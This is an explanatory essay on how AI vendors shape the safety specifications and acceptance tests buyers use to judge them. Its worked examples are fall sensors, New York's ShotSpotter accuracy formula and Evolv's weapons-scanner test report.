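# Letting vendors write the safety specification for the AI they sell

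## What a safety specification is and how sellers come to write it

A safety specification is the set of written terms that set out what a system must do, how well it must do it, how the parties will test it and who oversees it in use. When an organisation buys an AI system, these terms are usually in the contract or an annex, and they determine whether the buyer must accept the product and pay for it. The buyer is responsible for the system's use, but the people it affects are often others, such as pupils, patients or passers-by. In many purchases, the vendor (the company supplying the system) drafts the terms the buyer will later use to judge the system. This is a conflict of interest because the vendor gains from a particular result. The standard may still be good, since the vendor may know better than anyone what a good test would look like.

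Suppose a care home buys floor sensors that alert staff when a resident falls. The software gives each sudden movement a score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 60 or above. Before it pays, the home runs the system for three months while staff check every event by hand. Of the 1,000 events they record, 50 are real falls and the other 950 are dropped books, slammed doors and people sitting down hard.

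| | Real fall | No fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 135 | 180 |
| No alert | 5 | 815 | 820 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A metric is the quantity chosen to measure performance, and this table gives figures for at least two. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects, which here is 45 of 50 falls, or 90%. Precision is the share of the system's alerts that turn out to be real events, which here is 45 of 180, or 25%. The same sensors, over the same three months, would therefore pass a contract that requires 80% sensitivity and fail one that requires 80% precision.

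"Threshold" refers to two numbers here. The alert threshold is the score of 60 at which the system calls for help, and the pass threshold is the 80% that the contract requires. Changing the alert threshold can determine whether the system meets the pass threshold. If the vendor raises the alert threshold to 90, for example, the sensors might catch 25 falls with only 5 false alarms. Precision would rise to 83% and pass, but sensitivity would drop to 50% and fail. The home would be much quieter at night, but twenty more residents would lie on the floor unnoticed.

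The three-month trial is the acceptance test, which a system must pass before the buyer takes delivery or puts it into use. The home also needs an oversight design, which sets who checks the system's outputs, when, and with what power to stop the system. For example, a night nurse might see every alert and have one minute to cancel it before a carer sets off. Buyers can write the oversight design into the contract and test it. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) describes how to turn an ethical principle into a concrete requirement and then into a procurement clause, with acceptance tests in which end users work through realistic scenarios. The care home's test would involve watching how a tired nurse handles three alerts at once, when on average three alerts in four are false.

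### Five choices, and how each can favour the seller

Any safety specification sets what to measure, what level counts as a pass, which data to test on, who counts the errors, and what happens if the system fails. A vendor can make each of these choices in its own favor without writing anything false.

Deciding what to measure includes deciding what the terms mean. Colleges buy "early warning systems" that flag students at risk of not finishing their programmes. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these purchases the vendor chooses the inputs, defines the outcome and decides what the model optimises, while the college can adjust little beyond the outputs, such as the score at which a student is flagged. The paper counts a prediction of success as the positive result, so a "false positive" is a struggling student the system doesn't flag. A buyer who assumes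 that a false positive is a false alarm would take "low false-positive rate" to mean few needless alerts, when in the paper it means that few struggling students are missed.

They also tried to repair such a system from outside. Using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, they built a research model, applied the limits a vendor's contract would impose, and tested six published methods for making the model's outputs fairer. The methods moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently shrinking the disparities, and two of them favoured groups that were already better off. The study covers only one college under simulated constraints, but it suggests that a buyer who had no say in the definitions can't count on regaining that influence later by adjusting the outputs.

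Setting the pass level is just as useful to a seller, though buyers can spot the advantage more easily. A vendor that knows from earlier sites that its sensors catch about 90% of falls can guarantee 85%, which sounds demanding but carries almost no risk for the vendor. That level may still be too low for a care home. An overall figure can also hide poor results in the place that matters most. If ten of the fifty falls happened in bathrooms and the sensors caught only six of those, they could still score 90% overall.

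Precision depends heavily on how rare the real event is, and whoever assembles the test data sets that rarity. Suppose the vendor tests on 500 staged falls and 500 harmless movements, and the sensors perform exactly as they did in the home, catching 90% of falls and wrongly alerting on about 14% of everything else. They would produce 450 correct alerts and 71 false ones. Precision would be 86%, compared with 25% in the home's own corridors, and the product would now pass on both metrics.

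Someone then has to count the errors, and the software doesn't record the falls it misses. If the official record consists of complaints sent to the vendor, and staff report only one of the five misses, measured sensitivity rises from 90% (45 out of 50) to 98% (45 out of 46). If the contract counts only the alerts that a nurse has checked and confirmed, the nurse's unpaid corrections also raise the product's measured precision.

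The last element is the consequence of failing. A clause that lets the vendor adjust and retest gives a weak product more chances to pass by luck. A product with a 30% chance of passing any single run has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three independent runs. If the remedy is worth 2% of the monthly fee, failure costs the vendor little. Support terms also matter. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a city that was struggling to reach its vendor and then learned that its contract allowed five support calls.

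### Why buyers hand over the drafting

Buyers let vendors write the specification mostly because the vendor knows the product and the buyers lack the staff. The UK's National Audit Office found that government had too few people with digital commercial skills and that departments had awarded digital contracts with too little preparation (Sanchez-Graells discusses the report in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* and other posts on the same blog). Internationally, Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* describes many agencies buying off-the-shelf AI without the expertise to vet vendors' claims. Standard forms also save time. Lawyers on both sides keep template agreements, and the vendor's template already includes its terms of service.

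Performance-based contracting also deliberately involves vendors in writing the specification. The buyer states the outcome it wants and leaves the method, and sometimes the measures, to the supplier. Under US federal rules, bidders have been able to write the work statement themselves in response to a short list of objectives. This approach leaves the supplier free to find a better method, and the buyer avoids paying for compliance with its own bad instructions. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) favours outcome-driven buying for state governments, with short contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal". The weak point is turning the outcome into a measure. The home can state by itself that it wants "fewer residents lying undiscovered after a fall", but translating that into a number, a test and a pass level takes the expertise it was trying to buy.

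There is a strong case for letting the vendor take that step. A company with two hundred installations has seen its product fail in ways that a first-time buyer wouldn't think to ask about. Buyers who draft alone may well demand the impossible, such as 99% sensitivity with no false alarms. Careful vendors then stay away, and the contract goes to one that doesn't expect anyone to check. A vendor can also spread the cost of designing a proper test over all its customers. Where several vendors compete, the buyer can learn what to ask by comparing their proposals, and a vendor will find it hard to disown a promise it wrote itself.

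Some evidence supports this. In American defence buying, the customer traditionally drafts the solution rather than the developer. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) judges this approach incompatible with AI development. It also argues that long and confusing performance specifications are costly and risky for AI firms and help to keep them from bidding. Firms have an interest in complaining about this, but a buyer still has a problem if good suppliers avoid it. Johnson and colleagues give a more direct example, in which a drone vendor disclosed where its autonomous system performed badly, information an outsider could not easily have supplied, and the city rewrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of those places.

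The case depends on the buyer being able to tell a good proposal from a flattering one. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni studied what happens when customers can't. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), they used the term "credence qualities" for features that a customer can't judge in normal use even after paying. For example, a patient whose appendix has been removed feels much the same whether or not it was diseased. The problem is worse when the expert who diagnoses the need also sells the remedy. A mechanic who earns £10 on a small repair and £30 on a large one makes £20 more by diagnosing the large fault.

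Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), worked out when a market keeps such a seller honest. If customers can verify which repair they received, equal profit margins on both repairs remove the reason to misdiagnose. If they can't verify it, but the seller is liable for a car that still doesn't run, one fixed price for either repair also removes that reason. Both results also assume, among other things, that customers are much alike and stay with whoever made the diagnosis.

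A fall-alert system is only partly a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The care home can soon verify how many alerts are false, because staff have to check each one, but it learns much less about the falls the sensors missed. Liability protects the home even less, because a vendor that writes the specification also defines failure, and so decides how much it will have to answer for.

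### What happens when public bodies buy AI

The most detailed account of this in practice is the study by Johnson and colleagues. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees who handle technology purchases or governance in seven US cities, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and read procurement handbooks, contract templates and AI policies where they could get them. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. The formal process is a request for proposals. The city describes its needs, vendors answer, a committee scores the answers and the winner negotiates a contract. A city could set an accuracy requirement during this process, but many AI tools are acquired without it. Staff buy them on purchasing cards under a cost limit, use free versions, accept donations, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated. For purchases under the limit,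 the cities accepted the vendor's terms of use unchanged.

*Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025), a later summary, concludes that most guidance written to improve AI procurement doesn't apply to the majority of AI acquisitions. "Majority" is based on what interviewees reported rather than a count of purchases. The sample leans towards large cities, which probably have more staff for this work than small ones, and the researchers spoke to no vendors.

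When cities did ask questions, the answers didn't always help. A privacy manager described asking vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how well a statistical model fits its data, but not knowing what value would be good enough. Vendors tested on their own private datasets, so their figures weren't comparable. Several refused to break accuracy down by demographic group. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use paywalled systems, and some employees regretted the terms after harms appeared. One city that wanted to monitor a gunshot detector got neither results nor guidance from the vendor, so it had to invent its own metrics.

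The contracts largely match what these interviews suggest. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida and found that 77% were standard boilerplate. Transparency terms such as audit rights made up 5.3%, and fairness and accountability terms, including bias testing, made up 2.4%. In work presented at the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), Giulia Cusenza reviewed state contracts on several points, including acceptance testing, and judged them often inadequate as a means of regulating AI. She attributes this to weak bargaining power, information gaps and generic templates.

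Buyers write boilerplate too. All seven cities in the interview study had their own templates, written to protect the city. But if a general IT template covers data security and not error rates, the only terms on error rates are whatever the vendor's documents contain. This gap spreads when other governments copy the terms. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in a dataset from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, went through one cooperative purchasing platform, where a lead state negotiates terms that others adopt. The average contract ran for seven years.

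Cities have tried to close the information gap by asking vendors to describe their systems on a standard form. The best-known form is the AI FactSheet from the GovAI Coalition, an alliance of US state and local governments. It has 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance and bias. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 39 completed FactSheets and scored them from 1 to 3 on a published transparency rubric. Two reviewers rated each FactSheet and settled their differences. The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

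Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score on use and context. Twenty-two earned the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a metric without giving a number. Among the rest, one offered "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. Some vendors answered the performance question with business figures, such as a cut of 70 to 90 percent in the time it takes to write a report. Such a figure may be true and useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong.

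The interviews suggest that the gaps come less from concealment than from the form serving too many purposes. The Coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them as advertising. They also worry that competitors will learn their methods through public-records requests, and those who build on another company's model often can't see its training data. The scores measure what vendors disclose when a buyer asks openly and accepts whatever comes back. Vendors might tell a serious customer more in private or agree to more in a contract. Kim and Kesari want states to make such sheets a condition of award and renewal. That would fill in the blank fields, but Kuehnert and colleagues found the Coalition checking mainly for completeness, and a complete form wouldn't help a buyer much more if its numbers had no test data behind them. They recommend against certifying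 quality on these answers alone, and propose adding audits, pilots and system testing.

### Regulation by contract

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, thinks the problem is more fundamental than forms and training. The British government chose not to legislate on public-sector AI and told public bodies to buy it "confidently and responsibly" under broad principles such as fairness and safety. Each buyer therefore has to turn those principles into enforceable terms. Sanchez-Graells calls this "regulation by contract" in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and argues that it can't work.

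Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges*, disputes two assumptions. The first is that the purchasing office can discipline both the vendor and the colleagues who want the system. In practice the office works for those colleagues, who may be happy to relax an accuracy requirement to meet their own targets. The second is that the buyer makes the rules and the vendor follows them. He uses accuracy to show why this fails. No law can sensibly require 90% accuracy from every system, because the harm caused by an error differs so much between uses. Someone therefore has to set the level for each purchase, along with the metric, the measurement period and the number of consecutive faulty outputs the buyer will tolerate, and then keep revisiting these terms. When a tech company negotiates with an understaffed public body, he expects the company to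 influence or even set the terms, and afterwards to assess itself against them.

Official templates offer limited help. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells reviews the March 2025 version of the European Union's model contract clauses, in which the article on accuracy leaves the substance to an annex that is blank. The European Commission issued an earlier set with a warning that it contained no conditions on acceptance. Sanchez-Graells also notes that procurement law limits how precisely buyers may prescribe technical requirements, because they must keep competition open and consider equivalent solutions.

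His remedy is an independent authority that would certify industry standards before buyers rely on them, write standards where none deserve approval, and license each public-sector use of AI. In *Procuring AI is a risky activity* (Open Contracting Partnership, 2024), he compares AI with toys, pointing out that nobody expects a school to test the paint on the toys it buys. But a laboratory can approve a paint without knowing which toy it will cover, whereas the risk of an AI system depends on where it is used. He therefore doesn't trust private auditors to fill the gap either, and warns that buyers could move from a "market for lemons", in which they can't tell good AI from bad, to another in which they can't tell good audits from bad.

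The published response to the article has been favorable. The legal scholar Orla Lynskey, who reviewed it for Jotwell, writes that it dispels the common belief, which she had shared, that procurement law would restrain private vendors. She leaves aside whether the authority it proposes is politically feasible. Others hold the view the article criticizes but do not respond to its argument. Kim and Kesari call procurement the "first line of defense" and note that better clauses need no new legislation. Felix-Anselm van Lier, in an article announced by the Blavatnik School of Government, also proposes using strategic procurement to govern AI.

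Sanchez-Graells argues from the structure of the bargain and doesn't measure how often vendors end up setting the terms. The city interviews support his points about skills and information, but they also include a case that his account would make unlikely. One IT director worked in a city that required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information on its model's performance was proprietary, she had the authority to refuse, and the city didn't buy the system.

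## Gunshot detection in New York and an accuracy formula without false alarms

The New York City Police Department (NYPD), the largest police force in the United States, obtained a contract with a numerical accuracy standard and a financial penalty for missing it, which most of the cities in those interviews lacked. The contract covers ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire and alerts the police. Its maker, SoundThinking (called ShotSpotter until April 2023), must score at least 90% on an agreed formula or give back part of its fee. Each false alarm slightly raises that score rather than lowering it.

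### How an alert reaches the police

The sensors are ordinary microphones mounted high above the street. According to NYPD's *ShotSpotter* (2026), the department's public policy on the system, once at least three of them pick up a sudden, sharp sound, the system sends the time, the location and a short audio clip to the company's Incident Review Center. Software filters out noises such as helicopters and fireworks. Company employees listen to each remaining sound and look at its sound wave and the number of sensors that picked it up. They dismiss most sounds and publish alerts for the rest, usually in under a minute. On average in June 2023, an alert reached the police 43 seconds after the noise, dispatchers took another 50 seconds to assign a patrol, and the patrol took 3 minutes to arrive.

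In its draft policy, the NYPD said that ShotSpotter doesn't use artificial intelligence. The department removed this statement after public commenters pointed out that the industry has no standard definition of the term. In its sales material, however, the company attributes the first round of filtering to "sophisticated AI software".

In the care home, the alert threshold was a number in the software, but here it also depends on how confident a reviewer feels. Under ShotSpotter's *Respond Services Agreement* (2022), an unsigned contract with the city of DeSoto, Texas, reviewers send an alert when they are confident that a sound is gunfire and also when they are uncertain, but then they label it "Probable Gunfire". They hold back only the sounds they think are unlikely to be gunfire. The company therefore decides how doubtful a sound can be and still be reported to the police, and its accuracy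 score depends on those decisions.

### A score that rises with every alert

New York signed its first ShotSpotter agreement in 2014 and has since extended the system to about 90 square miles. The NYPD added the 90% standard when it renewed the contract in 2021, and the target took effect in March 2022. Brad Lander, then the city's elected comptroller, examined the arrangement in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024. His auditors give the formula as follows:

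performance rate = published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

A missed incident is a confirmed outdoor shooting inside the coverage area that the sensors didn't detect. A false negative is a shooting that the sensors picked up but the software or a reviewer dismissed as something else. The company supplies the number of alerts, and the police report the errors. If the accuracy rate for any borough falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the company credits the city with two weeks of that borough's fees.

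In February 2022 the company published 105 alerts in Manhattan. The sensors missed 25 known shootings, and the company wrongly dismissed 5 more. Suppose reviewers had also published 165 alerts for fireworks and backfiring cars.

| Manhattan, February 2022 | As recorded | With 165 false alerts added |
|---|---|---|
| Published alerts | 105 | 270 |
| Missed incidents | 25 | 25 |
| False negatives | 5 | 5 |
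| Performance rate | 105 / 135 = 78% | 270 / 300 = 90% |
| Against a 90% target | Fail | Pass |

The system would now pass with the same 30 shootings undetected. Even if all 105 original alerts were real gunfire, precision would have dropped from 100% to 39%. (The real February result cost the company nothing, because the target started a month later.)

In general, the company passes if it publishes at least nine alerts for every known error. In December 2022 Manhattan had 143 alerts and 18 errors, so the company fell 19 alerts short of the 162 it needed.

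When a reviewer is unsure whether a sound was gunfire, publishing an alert is better for the accuracy rate than dismissing the sound. If it was gunfire, the alert avoids a false negative. If it wasn't, the alert still adds one to both the numerator and denominator, which raises the rate slightly, whereas dismissing the sound would have left the rate unchanged. The auditors didn't accuse the reviewers of inflating the rate, and a company that sent patrols to fireworks every night might lose the customer.

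The formula looks like sensitivity, and would equal it if every alert were real and the police knew about every miss. Suppose only 14 of Manhattan's 105 alerts were real, which is about the 13% that officers confirmed across the city in June 2023. The system would then have caught 14 of 44 known shootings, or 32%.

The number of misses is probably too low as well. In a letter replying to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) cites a police estimate that 75 to 80 percent of shots-fired incidents in New York go unreported to 911. The company uses this figure to argue that the city needs sensors, but it also implies that many shootings the sensors miss leave no record. If the 30 known errors were a quarter of the real total, Manhattan's rate would have been 47 percent, even if every alert had been real.

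The company also loses little money when it misses the target. Its letter lists four credits between April 2022 and June 2024, totaling $90,756, or about half of one percent of its fees for the period. In July 2022 the rate fell below 90% in four of the five boroughs, but only Manhattan had a second month below 90% that quarter, so the company gave back $23,173.

### What officers found when they arrived

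The auditors compared the alerts with police records of what officers found at the scene. The police count an alert as a confirmed shooting if there is evidence such as a gun, shell casings, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call reporting a shooting. An alert is "unfounded" if officers found another cause, such as firecrackers. All other alerts are "unconfirmed".

| June 2023, whole city | Alerts | Share |
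|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

Under the contract's formula, the system scored between 90% and 97% in every borough that month. Officers spent an average of 20 minutes on each unfounded alert and 32 minutes on each unconfirmed one, totaling 426.9 hours. That is about 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer answered each alert, and twice as many if two did.

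The other sampled months were similar, with officers confirming between 8% and 20% of alerts. The auditors chose July 2022 because it had the lowest contract score of the financial year, yet it had the highest share of confirmed alerts in the sample. One month is weak evidence, and summer shootings may explain the high share, but the contract score and the confirmation rate can move in opposite directions.

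An unconfirmed alert means only that officers found no proof either way, so it isn't necessarily a false alarm. A buyer can't judge the product from the June 2023 figures, because the system's precision that month could have been anywhere from 13% (if none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts was gunfire) to 95% (if all of them were).

The police and the company give good reasons to expect real gunfire among the unconfirmed alerts. A revolver doesn't eject its casings, and someone firing from a car may drive off with them. Some shooters pick up their casings because police can trace them. Many shots hit nobody, and witnesses often refuse to talk. Most alerts come in the evening or early morning, when officers have little access to private cameras and may struggle to search the ground. The NYPD adds that the great majority of alerts lead to a complaint report and a follow-up by detectives, who may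 confirm a shooting later, but it doesn't track those later confirmations, so their number is unknown. Bratton, Morial and Clark, a group that includes SoundThinking's chief executive and the police commissioner in office when New York first bought the system, say it is dangerous to assume that an alert without immediate physical confirmation came from some other loud noise.

Lander made that assumption when he said in a press release, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (New York City Comptroller, 2025), that the system sends officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". His auditors had found that officers could attribute only 5% of the June 2023 alerts to another cause.

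In its letter, SoundThinking links to recordings of five alerts that the NYPD never confirmed, and says that even an untrained listener can tell they are gunshots. The recordings show that some unconfirmed alerts are real, but the company picked the five from thousands, so they don't show how many. Independent listeners could learn far more from a random sample of the clips, which the police can already play.

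Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defender organisation that opposed renewing the contract, obtained police data covering a much longer period. Officers confirmed 16.57% of the 75,266 alerts between March 2015 and August 2024. Alerts rose by 200 to 250% around the Fourth of July and by even more around some New Year's Eves, while the share confirmed fell. This suggests that many holiday alerts were fireworks, although some people fire guns into the air on those nights. BDS also argues that New York's police work can't be the reason for the low confirmation rate, since rates are low in other cities. That argument is weaker, because shell casings may be just as hard to find in Boston or Houston.

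### Who wrote the standard

The auditors say in one place that the NYPD set the standard, and in another that it is a formula the police and the company agreed on. We can't tell from either description who drafted it, but the company's contracts with other cities provide some evidence.

The oldest of them is the City of South Bend's *ShotSpotter Services Agreement* (2017), which uses the company's standard terms, with a 2015 copyright notice. The company agrees to design a system that detects at least 80% of unsuppressed outdoor gunfire and locates it to within 25 metres. Under the contract, reviewers also sent alerts when they were uncertain, and the service levels set no limit on false alarms. The company's own terms therefore included the basic measure, a share of outdoor gunfire located within 25 metres, about five years before New York's target took effect.

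The DeSoto contract is closer still. In it, the company promises to detect and locate 90% of outdoor gunfire within 25 metres, and the main sentence matches New York's almost word for word, including the condition that shooters use "standard, commercially available rounds greater than .25 caliber". The contract dates from a few months after New York's target began, so the company could have copied the NYPD's wording into its template. But ShotSpotter (2021) had already said publicly in July 2021 that it promised customers 90% in its service agreements, so the police most likely accepted the company's measure and then bargained over how to apply it.

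If so, they bargained fairly well. The company says that its other customers measure performance across the whole coverage area, while New York measures each borough separately. Without that change, a citywide average could easily have hidden Manhattan's failures. New York also gets two weeks of fees for a failed quarter, while DeSoto would get one week, and only if the company missed at least two of three standards, which cover detection, review speed and time online. The company would therefore owe DeSoto nothing if the system missed half the gunfire but met the other two standards.

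The two formulas also differ slightly. DeSoto's counts "Gunfire Incidents" that the system located accurately, so on a strict reading an alert for fireworks shouldn't count. But the contract requires "physical or other credible evidence" only for the company's misses and location errors, so nobody has to prove that an alert was gunfire. The New York auditors used the terms on the company's own scorecard, which they considered essentially the same as the contract's, and every published alert counted as a success.

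DeSoto's request for proposals listed "error rate" among the factors for comparing bids. The company answered "Complies", repeated its 90% detection guarantee and described how its reviewers minimise false alerts, but gave no figure for how often false alerts still occur. The contract also includes a clause requiring courts to read it "as if all Parties prepared this Agreement". Courts often interpret an unclear term against whoever drafted it, and this clause removes that protection for the buyer.

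The company has contradicted itself about the guarantee. In 2021 it said it promised its customers 90%. In its 2024 letter it told Lander that New York's 90% was "a more stringent level than is required with any other ShotSpotter customer", although it had offered DeSoto the same level two years earlier. It may have meant the borough-by-borough measurement, which does appear to be stricter, but it described the 90% level itself as more stringent.

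The company also calls this measure an "accuracy rate". Most readers would take 90% accuracy to mean that nine alerts in ten are right, but the formula doesn't measure that. The company's better-known claim of 97% accuracy across all customers has a similar weakness, since the company said in 2021 that this figure was based on what police departments reported back.

### Whose costs the formula leaves out

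The police don't accept that confirmed shootings are the right test. They say that ShotSpotter gets officers to victims sooner, gives a more precise location than a 911 caller can, and makes the work safer for officers, who also deter crime by turning up. They told the auditors that losing the system "may endanger the public". SoundThinking says that the audit "measures the wrong thing", because the number of lives the system saves matters most. It cites a federal estimate that a badly wounded person can bleed to death in three to five minutes, and a report from Oakland, California, where in one year police arranged emergency care after ShotSpotter alerts for 101 shooting victims who survived.

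New York's data partly supports this. In June 2023 officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than 911 calls about outdoor shots. This is well short of the five-minute advantage public figures had suggested, but the police point out that the comparison leaves out the time a witness takes to call. Of the 122 confirmed shootings that month, 33, or about one a day, had no matching 911 call, so the police might never have heard about them without the sensors.

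If a missed shooting can lead to a death and an empty trip takes up half an hour of a patrol's time, it makes sense to care much more about misses. The police also say that officers already on shift answer the alerts, so the trips don't require overtime. The contract formula roughly fits those priorities. The NYPD kept defending the system after the auditors explained what the formula left out, so it is hard to argue that the company tricked its customer. The auditors also found that the department generally oversaw the contract properly.

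The formula doesn't measure response times or survival, which the police and the company say they value. The NYPD wasn't comparing its response times for alerts and 911 calls until the auditors did. SoundThinking cites a study in St. Louis County, Missouri, which found about 30 percent fewer reported assaults in areas with ShotSpotter. A similar effect in New York would justify many trips on which officers find no evidence of a shooting, but the auditors concluded that the NYPD's data weren't sufficient to fully assess whether the system works there.

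Much of the burden of false alarms falls on the city and its residents. The city pays for the officers' time, and the auditors warned that unnecessary trips could add to overtime by tying up patrols. Residents have police arriving in their neighbourhoods expecting a gunman. Adjusting for population, BDS calculated that Black New Yorkers live in precincts with 93% more unconfirmed alerts than the city average, while white and Asian residents live in precincts with 50% fewer. The neighbourhoods with more of these alerts also stand to gain the most from a quick response, since the auditors found that the sensors were generally in the areas with the most shootings. Many residents might accept the trade if asked, but the contract has no figure for false alarms, so they can't see how many unnecessary trips they are accepting for each shooting detected.

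The NYPD told the auditors it was open to a better standard but said they hadn't proposed one. A simple addition to the 90% target would be a limit, perhaps 10%, on the share of alerts that officers find to be unfounded. The company would have met that limit in June 2023, when officers found 5% of alerts to be unfounded. The limit wouldn't catch fireworks that leave no trace, so the city would also need to check a sample of the recordings. The company could still send doubtful alerts, but it would no longer benefit from sending as many as possible.

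### The dispute over renewal

The contract was due to expire in December 2024, and the auditors advised the NYPD not to renew it without a fuller evaluation. The department replied that it couldn't complete one in time, although almost six months remained. City contracts must be registered, and on 5 February 2025 Lander declined to register the renewal because it included an optional extra year that city rules didn't allow and the NYPD had signed it without the necessary legal approvals. The audit wasn't a factor, because the comptroller can refuse registration only on procedural grounds. SoundThinking responded that the NYPD had asked for the extra year and that the two sides could easily fix the problem.

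Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. It said that the 90% obligation remained and that its average score in 2024 was 94%. The announcement doesn't mention a limit on false alarms or whether the comptroller had registered the contract. The planned term runs until December 2027, and the NYPD's February 2026 policy describes a system still in use.

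Other cities are making the same decision. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, reported in December that Phoenix had renewed its gunshot detection contract for $6 million and noted that there is limited data to show the technology works. Chicago is still looking for a replacement for ShotSpotter. Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, reported in November that the council had given the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. The City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025) recommended suspending competitive bidding so that the city could keep SoundThinking's service until 2030. That would save time, but the city would lose the chance to ask rival vendors what limit on false alarms they would guarantee.

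## Weapons detection in schools and the tests, purchase rules and human review that sellers shaped

New York's formula ignored false alarms, but an outside auditor could recompute it from police records. American schools that buy weapons detectors have had less information for checking performance. The maker of one scanner drafted the criteria for the scanner's best-known test, and Kansas lawmakers passed a purchase rule that only one company could meet. In Baltimore County, Maryland, people reviewed a false alert twice, but police still handcuffed a teenager who had been eating crisps.

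### A test built on the seller's criteria

Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner for schools, stadiums and hospitals. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. Evolv marketed the software as able to tell a gun from a phone, so nobody would have to stop or empty their pockets. Staff can adjust a "sensitivity setting", and a higher setting produces more alerts. In 2021 Evolv's chief executive said the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*.

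In October of that year, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. In this kind of test, which NCS4 calls an "operational exercise", security practitioners and industry experts watch a product at work and rate it against a list of criteria, with a top score of 3. NCS4 then publishes a report to help venues decide what to buy. Most of the detail about this exercise comes from *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* by IPVM, a security industry research firm that obtained more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts.

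Evolv paid for the test. A draft agreement lists the company as "sponsor" at a fixed price, which two people familiar with the costs put at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. The published report mentioned none of these payments. On the day it came out, an Evolv vice-president called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party".

Evolv also took the lead in writing the test criteria. NCS4 sent the company a template in July 2021. Evolv returned a first draft three weeks later and delivered the final version the day before the test. IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to anything on the list, though one NCS4 director said it was "a bit on the short side" and suggested adding features that Evolv liked to show in demonstrations. NCS4 doesn't treat this as irregular. Its web page, *Operational Exercise*, describes a service for vendors,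 with criteria that draw on the vendor's "intent and stated capabilities".

These criteria made a high score easy to reach. NCS4 usually asks whether a product detects an object at a stated rate. For knives, the criterion on Evolv's list was only whether the scanner was "capable of detecting" certain blades longer than five inches, with no rate given. Every item also carried the same weight, as IPVM points out in a second article, so detecting knives counted no more than showing a red icon when a tablet lost its connection. On a list of 30 equally weighted items, a scanner that scored zero for knives and full marks for everything else would average 2.9 out of 3.

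The evaluators also didn't test with laptops, umbrellas or other large harmless objects, although Evolv was well known for false alarms on them. This matters more in schools than in stadiums because so many pupils bring laptops and ring binders every day.

### Two versions of the report

NCS4 published its report in March 2022 with an overall score of 2.84 out of 3, which Evolv advertised as third-party validation. A longer version stayed private until the university released it to IPVM by mistake, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

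| | Public report | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 pages | 52 pages |
| Detection of metal weapons | One average score, 2.7 out of 3 | Eight separate scores |
| Large knives | No separate result | 1.3 out of 3, with 58% detected |
| Micro-compact pistols | No separate result | 92% detected |
| Evaluators' advice on knives | Left out | "Recommend full transparency to potential customers" |

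If knives scored 1.3 and all eight scores averaged 2.7, the other seven averaged about 2.9. The scanner was good at finding guns and poor at finding knives, but a reader of the public version would think it was slightly short of perfect on everything.

The 58% figure is approximate. BBC News reports that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, which fits 14 detections and 10 misses. IPVM gives an overall rate of 53%. The scanner missed some types of knife every time, so the rate depends on which knives were tested. None of these figures is compatible with detecting "all the large tactical knives".

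The emails show how the two versions came to differ. NCS4 circulated a draft in December 2021, and an Evolv executive replied that the results "appear lower than expected". In January Evolv listed several scores as "a bit low" and returned the draft with tracked changes. Its edits removed the 1.3 score, the finding that "knives were not consistently detected" and a statement that the system was "incapable of detecting every knife". Within days Evolv had sent back two drafts, one to publish and one to keep private. The report went through at least 14 drafts, and a warning that umbrellas and similar items "will" cause false alerts changed to "may". But when Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 the day before publication to delete a weak score for the audible alarm, NCS4 left the score in.

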